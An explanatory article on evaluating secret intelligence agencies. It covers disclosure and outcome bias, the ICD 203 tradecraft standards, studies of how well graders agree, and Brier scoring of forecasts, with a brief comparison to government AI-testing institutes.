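# How intelligence agencies are evaluated when their successes stay secret, and what this offers for judging AI institutes

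## Why a secret agency is hard to judge

Intelligence agencies are government bodies that gather information, much of it secretly, and tell officials what it means. They cost a great deal and their judgements inform decisions about war, so governments need a way to tell good agencies from bad ones. The ordinary ways of judging performance work poorly here. Anyone can check a weather service's forecasts against the weather, but an outsider judging an intelligence agency has only a few famous failures, the agency's own claims of success, and whatever someone chose to leak.

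### What the agencies produce

Agencies collect raw material such as intercepted messages and informants' reports, and analysts turn some of it into analytic products, which are finished reports or briefings that state the agency's judgements for officials. The official or body that receives a product, and may act on it, is the customer. The papers of one case from 1961 are now open. In September President Kennedy told an aide he wanted an assessment of the situation in Cuba, and at the end of October his national security adviser passed on word that the CIA should prepare it. On 3 November Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, wrote to the agency's director, Allen Dulles. Kent's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Board of National Estimates* (1961) was marked "Secret", and the public can read it only because the State Department later printed it in a volume of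 historical documents.

In a 2014 article in the magazine Policy Options, the Canadian defence scientist David Mandel relays Kent's view that most substantive intelligence is human judgement rather than hard fact, and that decision-makers most need judgements about future conditions. Some of these judgements are forecasts. One that Mandel quotes gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Others are warnings, which alert decision-makers to something harmful while there is still time to act.

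US intelligence agencies inform decisions but do not recommend policy, according to *Objectivity*, a page on the archived website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The customer decides how to act on an assessment, so an evaluator can't judge the assessment by the quality of the policy that followed it.

Most intelligence products stay classified because publishing them can undermine the agency's work. If ministers read an accurate account of their own closed meeting, they would start looking for the informant or the microphone. An honest list of what the analysts didn't know would show an adversary where to hide things. Publication can also spoil a forecast, since a government that learns its rival expects an attack in May may attack in April. Even the examples in Mandel's article omit sensitive details. One rates it almost certain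 (nine in ten) that distrust between "Country X" and "Group Y" will keep the two from forming a stronger alliance, which readers can't check without the names.

### What reaches the public

On 28 November 1961, seven months after the CIA-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy gave Dulles an award in front of the agency's staff. "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted," said Kennedy (1961), in *Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*. He was consoling his audience, but he was describing a real difference. Failures tend to become public on their own, because an invasion fails or a bomb goes off and reporters start asking who knew. A success often leaves nothing for the public to see. If an agency warns of an attack and the police arrest the plotters, no attack happens and the warning stays secret.

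Time's *The Silent Service*, a magazine portrait of the CIA, also observes that the agency's failures attract derisive headlines while its successes go undisclosed. It names some failures: the Bay of Pigs, a misreading of East German signals before the Berlin Wall went up, and a foolish attempt to bribe security police in Singapore. Only the misreading was a failure of analysis. The other two were failed operations, and they show almost nothing about whether the agency's reports were sound. So the public record leans towards failures, and it mixes failures of analysis with failures of operations.

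Most of the successes that become public come from the agency itself, which has a budget to defend and picks the cases. The claims may be true, but they are a poor sample. Leaks are no better, because an official who favours a policy can give a reporter the assessment that supports it and withhold the dissenting one, and an opponent can do the reverse. Either way, the reader sees one document without the others that would show whether it was typical.

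The public record can make the worse of two agencies look better, as an invented example shows. Suppose Agency A makes 1,000 judgements and gets 900 right. The public learns of half its failures (50) and 2% of its successes (18), so its visible record is 26% right. Agency B also makes 1,000 judgements but gets only 700 right. The public again learns of half the failures (150), but B seeks publicity and releases 30% of its successes (210). Its visible record is 58% right, more than twice A's figure.

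The general rule is that

visible odds of success = true odds × (share of successes disclosed ÷ share of failures disclosed).

For Agency A, the visible ratio is 9 × (0.02 ÷ 0.5) = 0.36, or 18 disclosed successes to 50 disclosed failures. An outsider sees only this ratio and can't work out the true one without knowing both disclosure rates. The agency has considerable control over one of those rates.

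### Outcome bias

Even if an agency disclosed everything, people could still misjudge it because of outcome bias, the error of grading a judgement by how things turned out instead of by what its author could have known at the time. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by the end of the year, and the government survives. Newspapers will call this an intelligence failure, but the forecast may have been sound, because one in five forecasts made at 80% should fail. If they all came true, the analyst would be understating the odds.

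Investigating failures one by one can make good analysts look bad. Suppose an analyst's 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that four in five come true. If the analyst makes ten of them about unrelated events, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A legislature that opened an inquiry after any failed forecast would therefore investigate nearly nine in ten of these analysts.

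A single failure is still some evidence. Suppose a careless analyst also writes "80%", but the events happen only half the time. Each forecast fails with probability 0.5 for the careless analyst and 0.2 for the sound one, so one failure multiplies the odds of carelessness by 2.5. That is a reason to look closer, but far from enough to conclude that the analyst is careless. Over fifty forecasts, the sound analyst would be expected to fail about ten times and the careless one about twenty-five, a difference that would be hard to miss. An evaluator therefore needs a long and complete record, which the public doesn't have.

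The same error leads people to praise a reckless claim that happens to come true. Hindsight makes things worse, because people who know how events turned out tend to remember the outcome as more predictable than it was. Investigators who start from a disaster will likewise find the signals that pointed to it more striking than they seemed at the time.

### Four things to judge

An evaluator with access to the agency's files does not have to rely on the public record. They can judge four things, each of which requires different evidence.

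| What to judge | The question | What the evaluator needs | Who can look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Does the product handle sources, assumptions and uncertainty properly? | The product, and ideally the material behind it | Internal graders, an ombuds |
| Accuracy | Did events happen about as often as the analysts said they would? | Many forecasts with probabilities, and the outcomes | Internal graders, researchers whom the agency lets in |
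| Usefulness | Did the product reach the customer in time and help? | Candid answers from customers | Interviewers with access to senior officials |
| Conduct | Did the agency obey the law and keep politics out of its analysis? | Files, and staff who are willing to talk | An inspector general, an ombuds, legislators, cleared boards |

A big advantage of judging reasoning is that a grader can do it on the day the product is finished, before anyone knows the outcome, which keeps outcome bias out. Graders use tradecraft standards, which are written rules for how an analytic product must handle sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and argument. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets these standards.

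A good grade for reasoning is evidence of accuracy only as far as the two are linked. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a paper on ICD 203, lists that link as one of three assumptions behind the directive. The others are that people can apply the standards consistently and that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning. If the link is weak, an agency could earn excellent marks for tradecraft while its forecasts got no better.

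Accurate analysis is also not always useful. Analysts can be right nearly all the time by forecasting that next month will look like this month, but their customers will learn nothing from it. A correct, well-argued report can arrive the day after the decision. Conduct has to be judged separately, because an agency can be right and useful while breaking the law. It can also allow politicisation, which means shaping analysis, or the evaluation of it, to suit a political preference. Customers may even like politicised analysis, so a satisfaction survey alone could reward it.

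### Who is allowed to look

Internal graders see the most of an agency's secret work. ODNI's *ICD 203* requires every US intelligence agency to evaluate its own products, with the directive's standards as the core criteria. ODNI also evaluates hundreds of finished products from all the agencies and interviews senior customers. The weakness of grading inside an agency is that the graders work for the organisation whose products they mark.

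ODNI has an ombuds, an official who hears complaints. The ombuds gives analysts confidential advice when they think someone has distorted their work, can start inquiries into bias or politicisation, and surveys analysts on how well the agencies preserve objectivity. Much of this depends on analysts being willing to speak up.

An inspector general is a government official who audits and investigates an agency and reports to its head and to the legislature. The State Department's *November 1961*, a list of documents from that month, includes an early example, a Top Secret memorandum of 24 November from the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, to Dulles about his survey of the Cuban operation. When Kennedy made his remark about trumpeted failures four days later, the agency had already examined its conduct in its most publicized failure, but the public could not read the result. The memorandum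 also went to the man who had been in charge of the agency throughout, which shows why it matters that an inspector general also reports to the legislature.

Legislators get some of their information about intelligence agencies secondhand. A provision in the U.S. Code's *Subchapter IV—Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence* requires the Director of National Intelligence to report every year to the congressional intelligence committees and both appropriations committees on complaints that agencies broke the ICD 203 standards. The report must give the number and themes of the complaints and list each product that drew one. Members of Congress can learn from it where analysts are unhappy, but not how often the analysts were right. A low count might mean that the analysis met the standards or that staff were afraid to complain.

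Cleared reviewers are outsiders authorised to read an agency's classified material. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board is a standing panel of such people. Their careers depend less on what they conclude than internal graders' careers do, though the president picks the board's members.

Accuracy is the exception among the nine tradecraft standards. On paper, somebody checks whether analysts "make accurate judgments and assessments". But Mandel writes in Policy Options that intelligence organisations hardly ever track how their forecasts turned out, which he attributes to the time it takes. In the Canadian case he describes, a manager, Alan Barnes, had started scoring his own division's forecasts before Mandel joined him to do the statistics. Many people had permission to look at those forecasts, but nobody did so systematically until Barnes took an unusual interest in their accuracy.

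### The exemption from public performance reporting

Most US federal agencies must report publicly on their own performance. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 introduced this requirement, and a January 2011 law rewrote it. Section 306 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires each agency to post a strategic plan with outcome-oriented goals on its public website. Section 1115 of Title 31 adds a yearly performance plan, with measurable goals wherever feasible. An agency that misses a goal must explain why and say how it will catch up.

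None of this binds the CIA, because section 306(f) defines "agency" as an executive agency other than the CIA, the Government Accountability Office, the Postal Service and the Postal Regulatory Commission. Section 1115(h) adopts the same definition for the performance plans and for the reporting sections that follow. The exclusion predates the 2011 rewrite, since the older wording of section 306, reproduced on a Defense Department reference page, also left out the CIA.

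The CIA is the only intelligence agency on that list. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, belongs to the Defense Department. The department is not exempt, but it may move properly classified parts of its performance plan into an appendix. A separate provision of the U.S. Code, on the systematic review of agency operations, does not cover the CIA or the NSA.

Secrecy alone doesn't fully explain the exemption, because secret goals could go in the classified appendix. The difficulty of measuring intelligence work doesn't explain it either. When work is hard to measure in numbers, section 1115(c) allows an agency to describe in words a minimally effective programme and a successful one, precisely enough for an independent reader to decide which has been achieved. Congress could have required this of the CIA but chose not to. The CIA still answers to its inspector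 general and to the committees, mostly in private, but this law doesn't require it to give the public a goal and explain any failure to meet it.

Government institutes that test AI models are now hard to judge for the same reason. The US centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified process to assess what AI models can do in cyber operations. The public may well find out if such an institute misses a dangerous model, but probably won't if it catches one and the developer quietly fixes it.

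## Grading the reasoning in reports

US intelligence agencies grade reasoning against ICD 203, an eight-page directive that grew out of two failures. Inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction mostly blamed the intelligence agencies. Congress responded in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created ODNI. Section 1019 requires someone to review finished products regularly and check whether analysts used all available sources, described how reliable those sources were, expressed uncertainty properly, separated intelligence from their own assumptions, and considered alternatives where appropriate.

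ODNI turned this list into a directive in 2007 and revised it in 2015. According to Bishop's *Benchmarking Best Practices* (2024), there were four tradecraft standards at first, then eight, and there have been nine since the revision.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Director of National Intelligence signed on 2 January 2015, is still in force. It has two technical amendments, neither of which changed the standards themselves. One made the ombuds more independent, and the other requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. Official pages differ on the latest revision, with an older ODNI page stopping at January 2015 and a newer government page adding an approval in June 2023. The later date is probably that of the training amendment, because Congress had enacted an annual training requirement in December 2022, according to a statutory note that CustomsMobile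 reproduces.

### What the directive asks for

The directive has five analytic standards. A product must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and informed by all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards. The first four are hard to judge from the finished report alone, because it won't show that a manager cut an inconvenient paragraph or that the customer received the report a day late. Failures of independence tend to come out in other kinds of review. *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes one that led the CIA to retract or revise 19 products in February 2026. Graders therefore mark the nine tradecraft standards, which analysts know by the one-word names in this table.

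| Standard | What the product must do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Sourcing | Identify the sources and methods behind its judgements, and describe what affects their credibility, such as access, motive, age or possible deception |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of the event and the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and explain what causes the uncertainty |
| 3. Distinguishing | Keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong |
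| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes, and name signs that would make them more or less likely |
| 5. Relevance | Address issues that matter to the customer, and their implications |
| 6. Logic | Put the main message first, support it with evidence and coherent reasoning, and acknowledge contrary information |
| 7. Consistency | Explain whether the judgement differs from earlier ones, and why |
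| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement that the information allows, state it precisely, and not avoid hard calls for fear of being wrong |
| 9. Visuals | Use maps, charts or images where they make the message clearer |

Analysts and managers had not always acted on these standards, though most of them are common sense, as critics of the directive point out. The main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants was an informant code-named Curve Ball. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, the only US intelligence official who had met him raised doubts about his credibility. A deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". A grader applying the sourcing standard would have asked why the finished report didn't mention those doubts. The reply also supports the critics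 who blame policymakers more than analysts for the failure, since a better-sourced report might not have changed the decision to go to war.

Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war recommended that analysts describe how robust their evidence is, be explicit about likelihood, and separate fact from opinion. These recommendations match the US standards on sourcing, on uncertainty, and on distinguishing intelligence from analysts' judgements. The inquiry also warned against letting repetition turn a supposition into a certainty. The US consistency standard offers only weak protection against this, because a report can meet it by stating that the judgement hasn't changed. The overlap between the two countries' lists is not strong evidence that the lists are right, since both came out of the same failure over Iraq.

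### Likelihood and confidence

Under the uncertainty standard, an analyst who expresses a likelihood must use a term from a fixed scale. Each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
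| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops customers from reading "likely" as 95%, but it's coarse. "Likely" covers everything from about 55% to 80%, and a minister might reasonably act on an 80% chance but not a 55% one. Neighbouring bands also share their endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The directive strongly discourages analysts from mixing terms from the two columns, because readers might think "likely" and "probable" mean different things.

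Confidence is separate from likelihood. Suppose one analyst gives a 50% chance that a tested coin will land heads, and another gives a 50% chance that a little-known general will stage a coup. The first analyst knows why the figure is 50%, but the second is close to guessing and should report low confidence. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

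The rule hasn't ended the confusion. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, traces the problem back several decades. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the experiment. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them. Agencies later settled on high, moderate and low but didn't agree on what the words mean. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Agencies now seem to use "moderate" by default in most products, and the label doesn't help readers distinguish between judgments if nearly every product carries it.

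In the paper's invented example of a nonsensical pairing, analysts say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgement. Weak evidence shouldn't make anyone 95% sure of an invasion. But an analyst with almost no reporting on Sylvania can still say there is almost no chance of an invasion tomorrow, because countries rarely invade each other on any given day. Likelihood depends partly on how common the event is, while confidence, as most agencies define it, depends mainly on sources. The paper leaves open whether the agencies should clarify confidence levels, rebuild them, replace them or leave them alone. Grading is difficult when two careful analysts can follow different definitions and both believe they have met the standard.

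### How a product gets its marks

The directive doesn't specify how graders should mark a product. ODNI's graders use a separate, unpublished 26-page Rating Scale. The best public description of the scale is a blog post by van Gelder, a member of the research group that ran the experiments described below.

Each year ODNI picks subjects or regions for review and grades a sample of each agency's reports. How it draws the sample matters because a random draw shows an agency's typical work, while nominated reports would show its best.

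Two graders then assess each product and agree on a mark for every standard: poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3). They explain the marks in comments and take account of the product's length, its purpose and how much time the analysts had. Another grader checks the result. Accuracy has its own three levels, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how the analyst states the judgement. Graders usually can't know on the day of publication whether a forecast will come true, so a good mark for accuracy means only that the judgement is clear enough to check later.

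The marks go into a database. The Rating Scale doesn't specify whether or how to combine the nine marks into one score, and the choice can affect which report ranks higher. Adding up the eight standards with numerical marks gives a maximum of 24. A report with no coherent logic could score 0 for logic, 3 for everything else, and 21 in total, while a report that was good on every standard would get only 16. Multiplying the marks would fix this, but any report that got 0 for visuals would then score 0 overall.

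The alternative is to set minimum marks, for example by requiring an excellent report to be excellent on logic and at least good on everything else. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman compared a rule of this kind with simply adding up the marks. Untrained graders agreed even less under the rule than under addition, perhaps because one disputed mark can pull down the whole grade. After training, one method produced more agreement with three graders and the other with two, so it's unclear which is more consistent.

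ODNI then reports its findings to the congressional intelligence committees, the heads of agencies and the heads of their training departments. It also publishes exemplary products every year with notes on what earned the high marks, and it has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards. Bishop describes more direct feedback at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, where editors experimented with tagging each correction with the standard it served. Analysts learn more from a tag such as "distinguishing" on a returned paragraph than from a score months later.

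Bishop also writes that the standards have steadily improved analysis, as measured by the graders' own scores. This is weak evidence, because analysts who know the marking scheme can learn to score higher without reasoning better. Inspectors general have reviewed the programmes from outside, but the public learns little from their reviews. The notice of the Defense Intelligence Agency Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Analytic Tradecraft Standards, Project 2022-2005* (2023) discloses that the inspectors made one recommendation to the agency, but not what it was.

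### One judgement, before and after

An invented example shows how the standards work. Suppose an analyst writes:

> Reporting indicates that Norland may well move against the port of Sela soon. We assess with high confidence that this is likely, given Norland's preparations.

The customer can't tell who reported this, what "move against" means or when "soon" ends. The second sentence breaks the rule against mixing confidence and likelihood. It also treats some unspecified activity as "preparations", which assumes the conclusion. A rewrite might read:

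> Norland is likely to blockade the port of Sela before 30 June. In March we judged a blockade unlikely. We have changed our view because satellite images from early May show three supply ships at the nearest naval base, and because an official on the naval staff reports that commanders have cancelled leave until July. The official has direct access and a good record, but may want the navy to look strong. We assume that the ships carry fuel for a long patrol; if they don't, a blockade is unlikely. The ships may instead be there for the yearly exercise, which has never used more than one supply ship. If they leave before 1 June, they were probably there for the exercise. A blockade would cut off most of Sela's grain within two weeks. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because only one source has described Norland's intentions.

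A grader might mark the two versions as follows.

| Standard | Original | Rewrite | Reason for the rewrite's mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sourcing | 0 | 3 | Describes both sources and one source's possible motive |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 3 | Separates likelihood from confidence and explains both |
| Distinguishing | 0 | 3 | States the assumption about fuel and what depends on it |
| Alternatives | 0 | 2 | Considers the exercise but gives no likelihood for it |
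| Relevance | 0 | 2 | Mentions grain but not what the customer could do |
| Logic | 1 | 3 | Leads with the judgement and supports it |
| Consistency | 0 | 3 | Explains the change since March |
| Visuals | 0 | 0 | Has no map, though one would help |
| Total out of 24 | 1 | 19 | |

The accuracy mark would also rise from "unclear", because anyone can check on 1 July whether there was a blockade. But the rewrite may still be wrong, and it would keep its 19 marks even if the ships turned out to have come for the exercise.

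### Whether graders agree

The marks are useful only if another grader would have given roughly the same ones. This property, called inter-rater reliability, is the most basic of the three assumptions that Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identified behind ICD 203. Researchers measure it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from differences between graders or from chance. It normally runs from 0 to 1. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent.

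Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman ran two experiments with university students, using reports on made-up intelligence problems. In the first, 41 students had half an hour to read a simplified Rating Scale and then graded 27 reports, with three students grading each report. Reliability was 0.29. In the second, 36 new students first spent 45 minutes in small groups, grading a practice report until they reached a consensus. Reliability for three graders rose to 0.61.

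The researchers credit the training, but the design makes it hard to tell how much it helped. They had picked the 13 reports in the second experiment because graders disagreed about them most in the first, and agreement on such reports would tend to rise even without training. Students who had trained together graded the same report, so their scores could match because of habits particular to their group rather than agreement about quality. With only ten reports graded by three people, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from −0.10 to 0.89.

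*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), a companion study, gives much firmer estimates of graders' reliability. Its 15 graders had postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays. After two hours of training, each grader marked all 64 reports over four days, in random order and without discussion. They used eight of the nine standards, because the ninth, consistency with earlier analysis, did not apply to made-up problems. A single grader's reliability was 0.37, which is poor. Averaging three graders' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90.

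The Spearman-Brown formula explains why numbers help so much. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability

*R* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a single grader's reliability is 0.35, then out of every 100 units of variance in the scores, 35 come from real differences between reports and 65 from grader error. Averaging four graders leaves the 35 units unchanged but divides the error by four, to 16.25, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is therefore 35 ÷ 51.25, or about 0.68. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer: 4 × 0.35 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.35) ≈ 0.68. Each additional grader adds less, and reaching 0.90 would take 17 graders.

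The results of *Better Together* fit the formula well, starting from the single-grader figure.

| Graders | Predicted reliability | Measured reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (starting value) | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

An easier way to improve agreement was to drop the standard on visuals. This raised the reliability of three graders from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as adding three more graders. Graders seem to disagree a lot about whether a report needed a chart.

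The formula assumes that graders make independent errors. If every grader prefers reports that support the agency's established view, averaging will not remove the preference, and the scores will agree closely while being wrong in the same direction. ODNI's two graders, unlike those in the experiment, discuss the product before settling on a mark. Discussion may catch mistakes, or the more senior grader may simply get their way. Marcoci and colleagues left this question open. They also left open whether experienced graders working on real products would agree more than their recruits did, since professionals know the standards better but real intelligence problems are messier.

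Unreliable grading is a bigger problem for judging a single report than for judging an agency. Suppose scores on individual reports have a standard deviation of 4 points, including grader error. If a single grader's reliability is 0.35, error alone has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so it could easily produce a 2-point gap between two reports. The average of 100 reports has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so a 2-point gap between two agencies' averages would be hard to explain by chance. The comparison between agencies works only if graders are spread across them, because if one harsh grader marks everything from the same agency, its average will be too low however many reports are sampled.

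Language models could in principle grade every product instead of a sample. But four runs of one model would share the same blind spots, so close agreement between them would be poor evidence that the model recognises good reasoning. So far, discussion of AI and tradecraft has concentrated on how analysts use AI. The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform*, an opinion piece, proposes that the standards should also require analysts to document the data that AI tools used, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. It also warns that tradecraft could become a performance for the bureaucracy, and longer checklists would add to that risk.

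### Whether high marks mean good reasoning

Graders can agree perfectly even if the standards they apply don't capture good reasoning. To test the standards, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman compared the students' scores with ratings from their own research team, who knew the problems and their solutions. When the researchers simply added up the marks, the correlation was 0.29 without training and 0.61 with it.

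A correlation of 0.61 is encouraging, but the expert ratings are not an ideal standard of comparison. The experts belonged to the team building the platform on which people wrote the reports, and they had rated the reports while testing it. They agreed well with each other, but they may have shared the same preferences. The problems also had known solutions and came with all the information needed to solve them. Intelligence analysts rarely work under those conditions, and the standards on sourcing and uncertainty matter most when information is missing.

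Some graders in *Better Together* felt that the scale rewarded the presence of a feature over its quality, so a report could gain marks for separating information from assumptions under neat headings, even if it did so badly. One recalled a report that scored very well for its clear message even though it didn't answer the question. Others complained that an analyst who explained a probability badly could get a lower mark than one who gave no explanation. Analysts who notice this will explain their probabilities less.

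Van Gelder adds that the standards are poorly separated. The sourcing standard covers sources, data and methods, so it is unclear what mark to give a product that describes its sources well but ignores its methods. The standards for logic and alternatives overlap, because much intelligence work consists of finding the best explanation, which requires weighing the others. An analyst who handles alternatives poorly may therefore lose marks under both.

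He also thinks the method wastes effort. To judge whether a report handled alternatives properly, a conscientious grader has to work out what the alternatives were, which can be as hard as writing the report. He suggests an expert could start from full marks and deduct points for each fault they find. That would probably be quicker, and good enough for deciding whether a draft needs more work. It would be worse for training, since a new analyst needs feedback on every standard, not only on the most glaring mistake. The 26 pages of guidance have too little detail for novice graders and too much for experts.

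Even so, van Gelder grants that the scale reflects decades of experience with what goes wrong in intelligence reports, and that no complex field has a perfect grading method. Its separate marks show an analyst what to fix, which a single overall impression would not. *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) surveyed 108 intelligence professionals, who strongly endorsed every part of ICD 203. This shows that agencies could use the standards without strong resistance from staff, though people can endorse a standard that doesn't work. Bishop reports that supporters and many critics agree that the standards are better than what came before, and he writes that they raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". That seems about right, because an assessor using the standards would catch the faults in the original Norland paragraph but may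 not be able to distinguish a competent analyst from a brilliant one.

### Whether good reasoning makes judgements accurate

Neither set of experiments tested the remaining assumption, that better reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers have called the agencies' reliance on this assumption a "massive institutional bet".

There are good reasons to expect some link. An analyst who considers the yearly exercise as an explanation is less likely to mistake it for a blockade. But the directive also tells analysts to use reasoning techniques meant to reduce bias, and there is little evidence that they work. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* cites a review by Stephen Coulthart of 12 techniques that a US government primer recommends. He found studies of only six and credible research on only three, and just one of those three had worked consistently.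 A technique that reduces overconfidence can also make analysts too timid.

*Better Together* found only a weak correlation (0.19) between marks for accuracy and marks on the other standards. For accuracy, the graders marked how clearly a report stated its judgement, not whether the judgement was true, so the correlation doesn't show that well-reasoned reports are inaccurate.

ODNI could test the assumption directly, since its database already holds tradecraft marks for real products. It would first have to score the judgements that have a stated likelihood and a deadline against what happened, then check whether products with higher marks had more accurate forecasts. It would have to compare questions of similar difficulty, because plentiful sources make it easier both to write a well-sourced report and to get the answer right. Otherwise, high marks could accompany accuracy even if the tradecraft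 contributed nothing.

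## Scoring forecasts against what happened

To learn whether an agency's forecasts are accurate, an evaluator has to compare many of them with what happened. Meteorologists have had a good formula for this since 1950, and the arithmetic is quick. Most of the work is turning a report's sentences into forecasts that anyone can score, and many of the sentences turn out to be too vague for that.

### From sentences to scores

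The evaluator first lists every forecast in the reports, counting repeated ones only once. Conditional forecasts usually have to be dropped. When an analyst writes that the army will seize power if the president dies, nobody can check the forecast while the president is alive.

Next, the evaluator has to turn words into probabilities. This is easy with a fixed scale such as the one in ICD 203, because the evaluator can take the middle of each band and count "likely" as 67.5%. Words such as "could" and "might" aren't on that scale. If an agency has no scale, the evaluator can ask several readers what probability the text implies and average their answers. If the answers are far apart, the report didn't make a meaningful forecast.

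The evaluator then sets a deadline for the event and decides what will count as it happening and which sources will settle the question. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) gives a fictional passage in which one group "might seek to confront" a rival militia, which could lead to widespread fighting. The matching question is whether, before 1 January 2014, the two groups will have a clash that kills at least 100 of their members within a week, including at least ten on each side. Anyone could answer this from news reports, but the question is narrower than the passage, since fighting that killed 90 people every week for a year would not count.

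Finally, people other than the forecast's author record what happened, because an analyst who forecast that relations between two countries would "worsen" can nearly always find some evidence that they did. It also helps if the people recording outcomes don't know the stated probability, and if two of them judge some of the same forecasts, to show how often they agree.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, took Canadian intelligence reports from March 2005 to December 2011 through these steps.

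| Stage | Number left | What dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 | |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | Explanations and conditional forecasts |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 | Forecasts that used words like "could" or "might" |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | Mostly forecasts too imprecise to settle either way |
| Final set | 1,514 | 30 forecasts by teams and 18 with missing data |

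About a third of the unconditional forecasts were left out of the scoring, mostly because their wording was imprecise. This could make the analysts look more accurate than they are. If they write "might" when they are unsure, the forecasts that remain will be the ones they found easiest.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

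*B* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the gap stops analysts from gaining by exaggerating. Suppose an analyst believes an event has a 30% chance. If the evaluator used the plain gap, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%, so the analyst would do better to say 0%. With squared gaps, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, and the analyst does best by giving the honest answer. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Another proper rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the analyst gave to whatever happened. It penalizes confident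 mistakes much more, and an analyst who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

A single Brier score doesn't tell an agency what to fix, but it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, the evaluator groups forecasts that share a stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the squared gap between that share and the base rate for the whole set, averaged in the same way. Outcome uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and is highest, at 0.25, when half the events happen.

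Suppose an agency gives 50 events a 90% chance of happening, and 48 of them happen. It gives another 50 a 10% chance, and 4 happen. The events happened 96% of the time in the first group and 8% in the second, and the base rate across both groups is 52%.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error | 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.96)² + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.08)² | 0.002 |
| Resolution | 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.52)² + 0.5 × (0.08 − 0.52)² | 0.1936 |
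| Outcome uncertainty | 0.52 × 0.48 | 0.2496 |
| Brier score | 0.002 − 0.1936 + 0.2496 | 0.058 |

Scoring each forecast directly gives the same answer. The agency favored the correct outcome in 94 forecasts, which score 0.01 each, and the wrong one in six, which score 0.81 each. The scores add up to 5.8, or an average of 0.058 per forecast.

An analyst who answered 52% to all 100 questions would have perfect calibration but no resolution and would score 0.2496. So nearly all of the agency's advantage comes from telling likely events from unlikely ones. Its small calibration error comes from underconfidence, because both groups of forecasts should have been closer to 0% or 100%.

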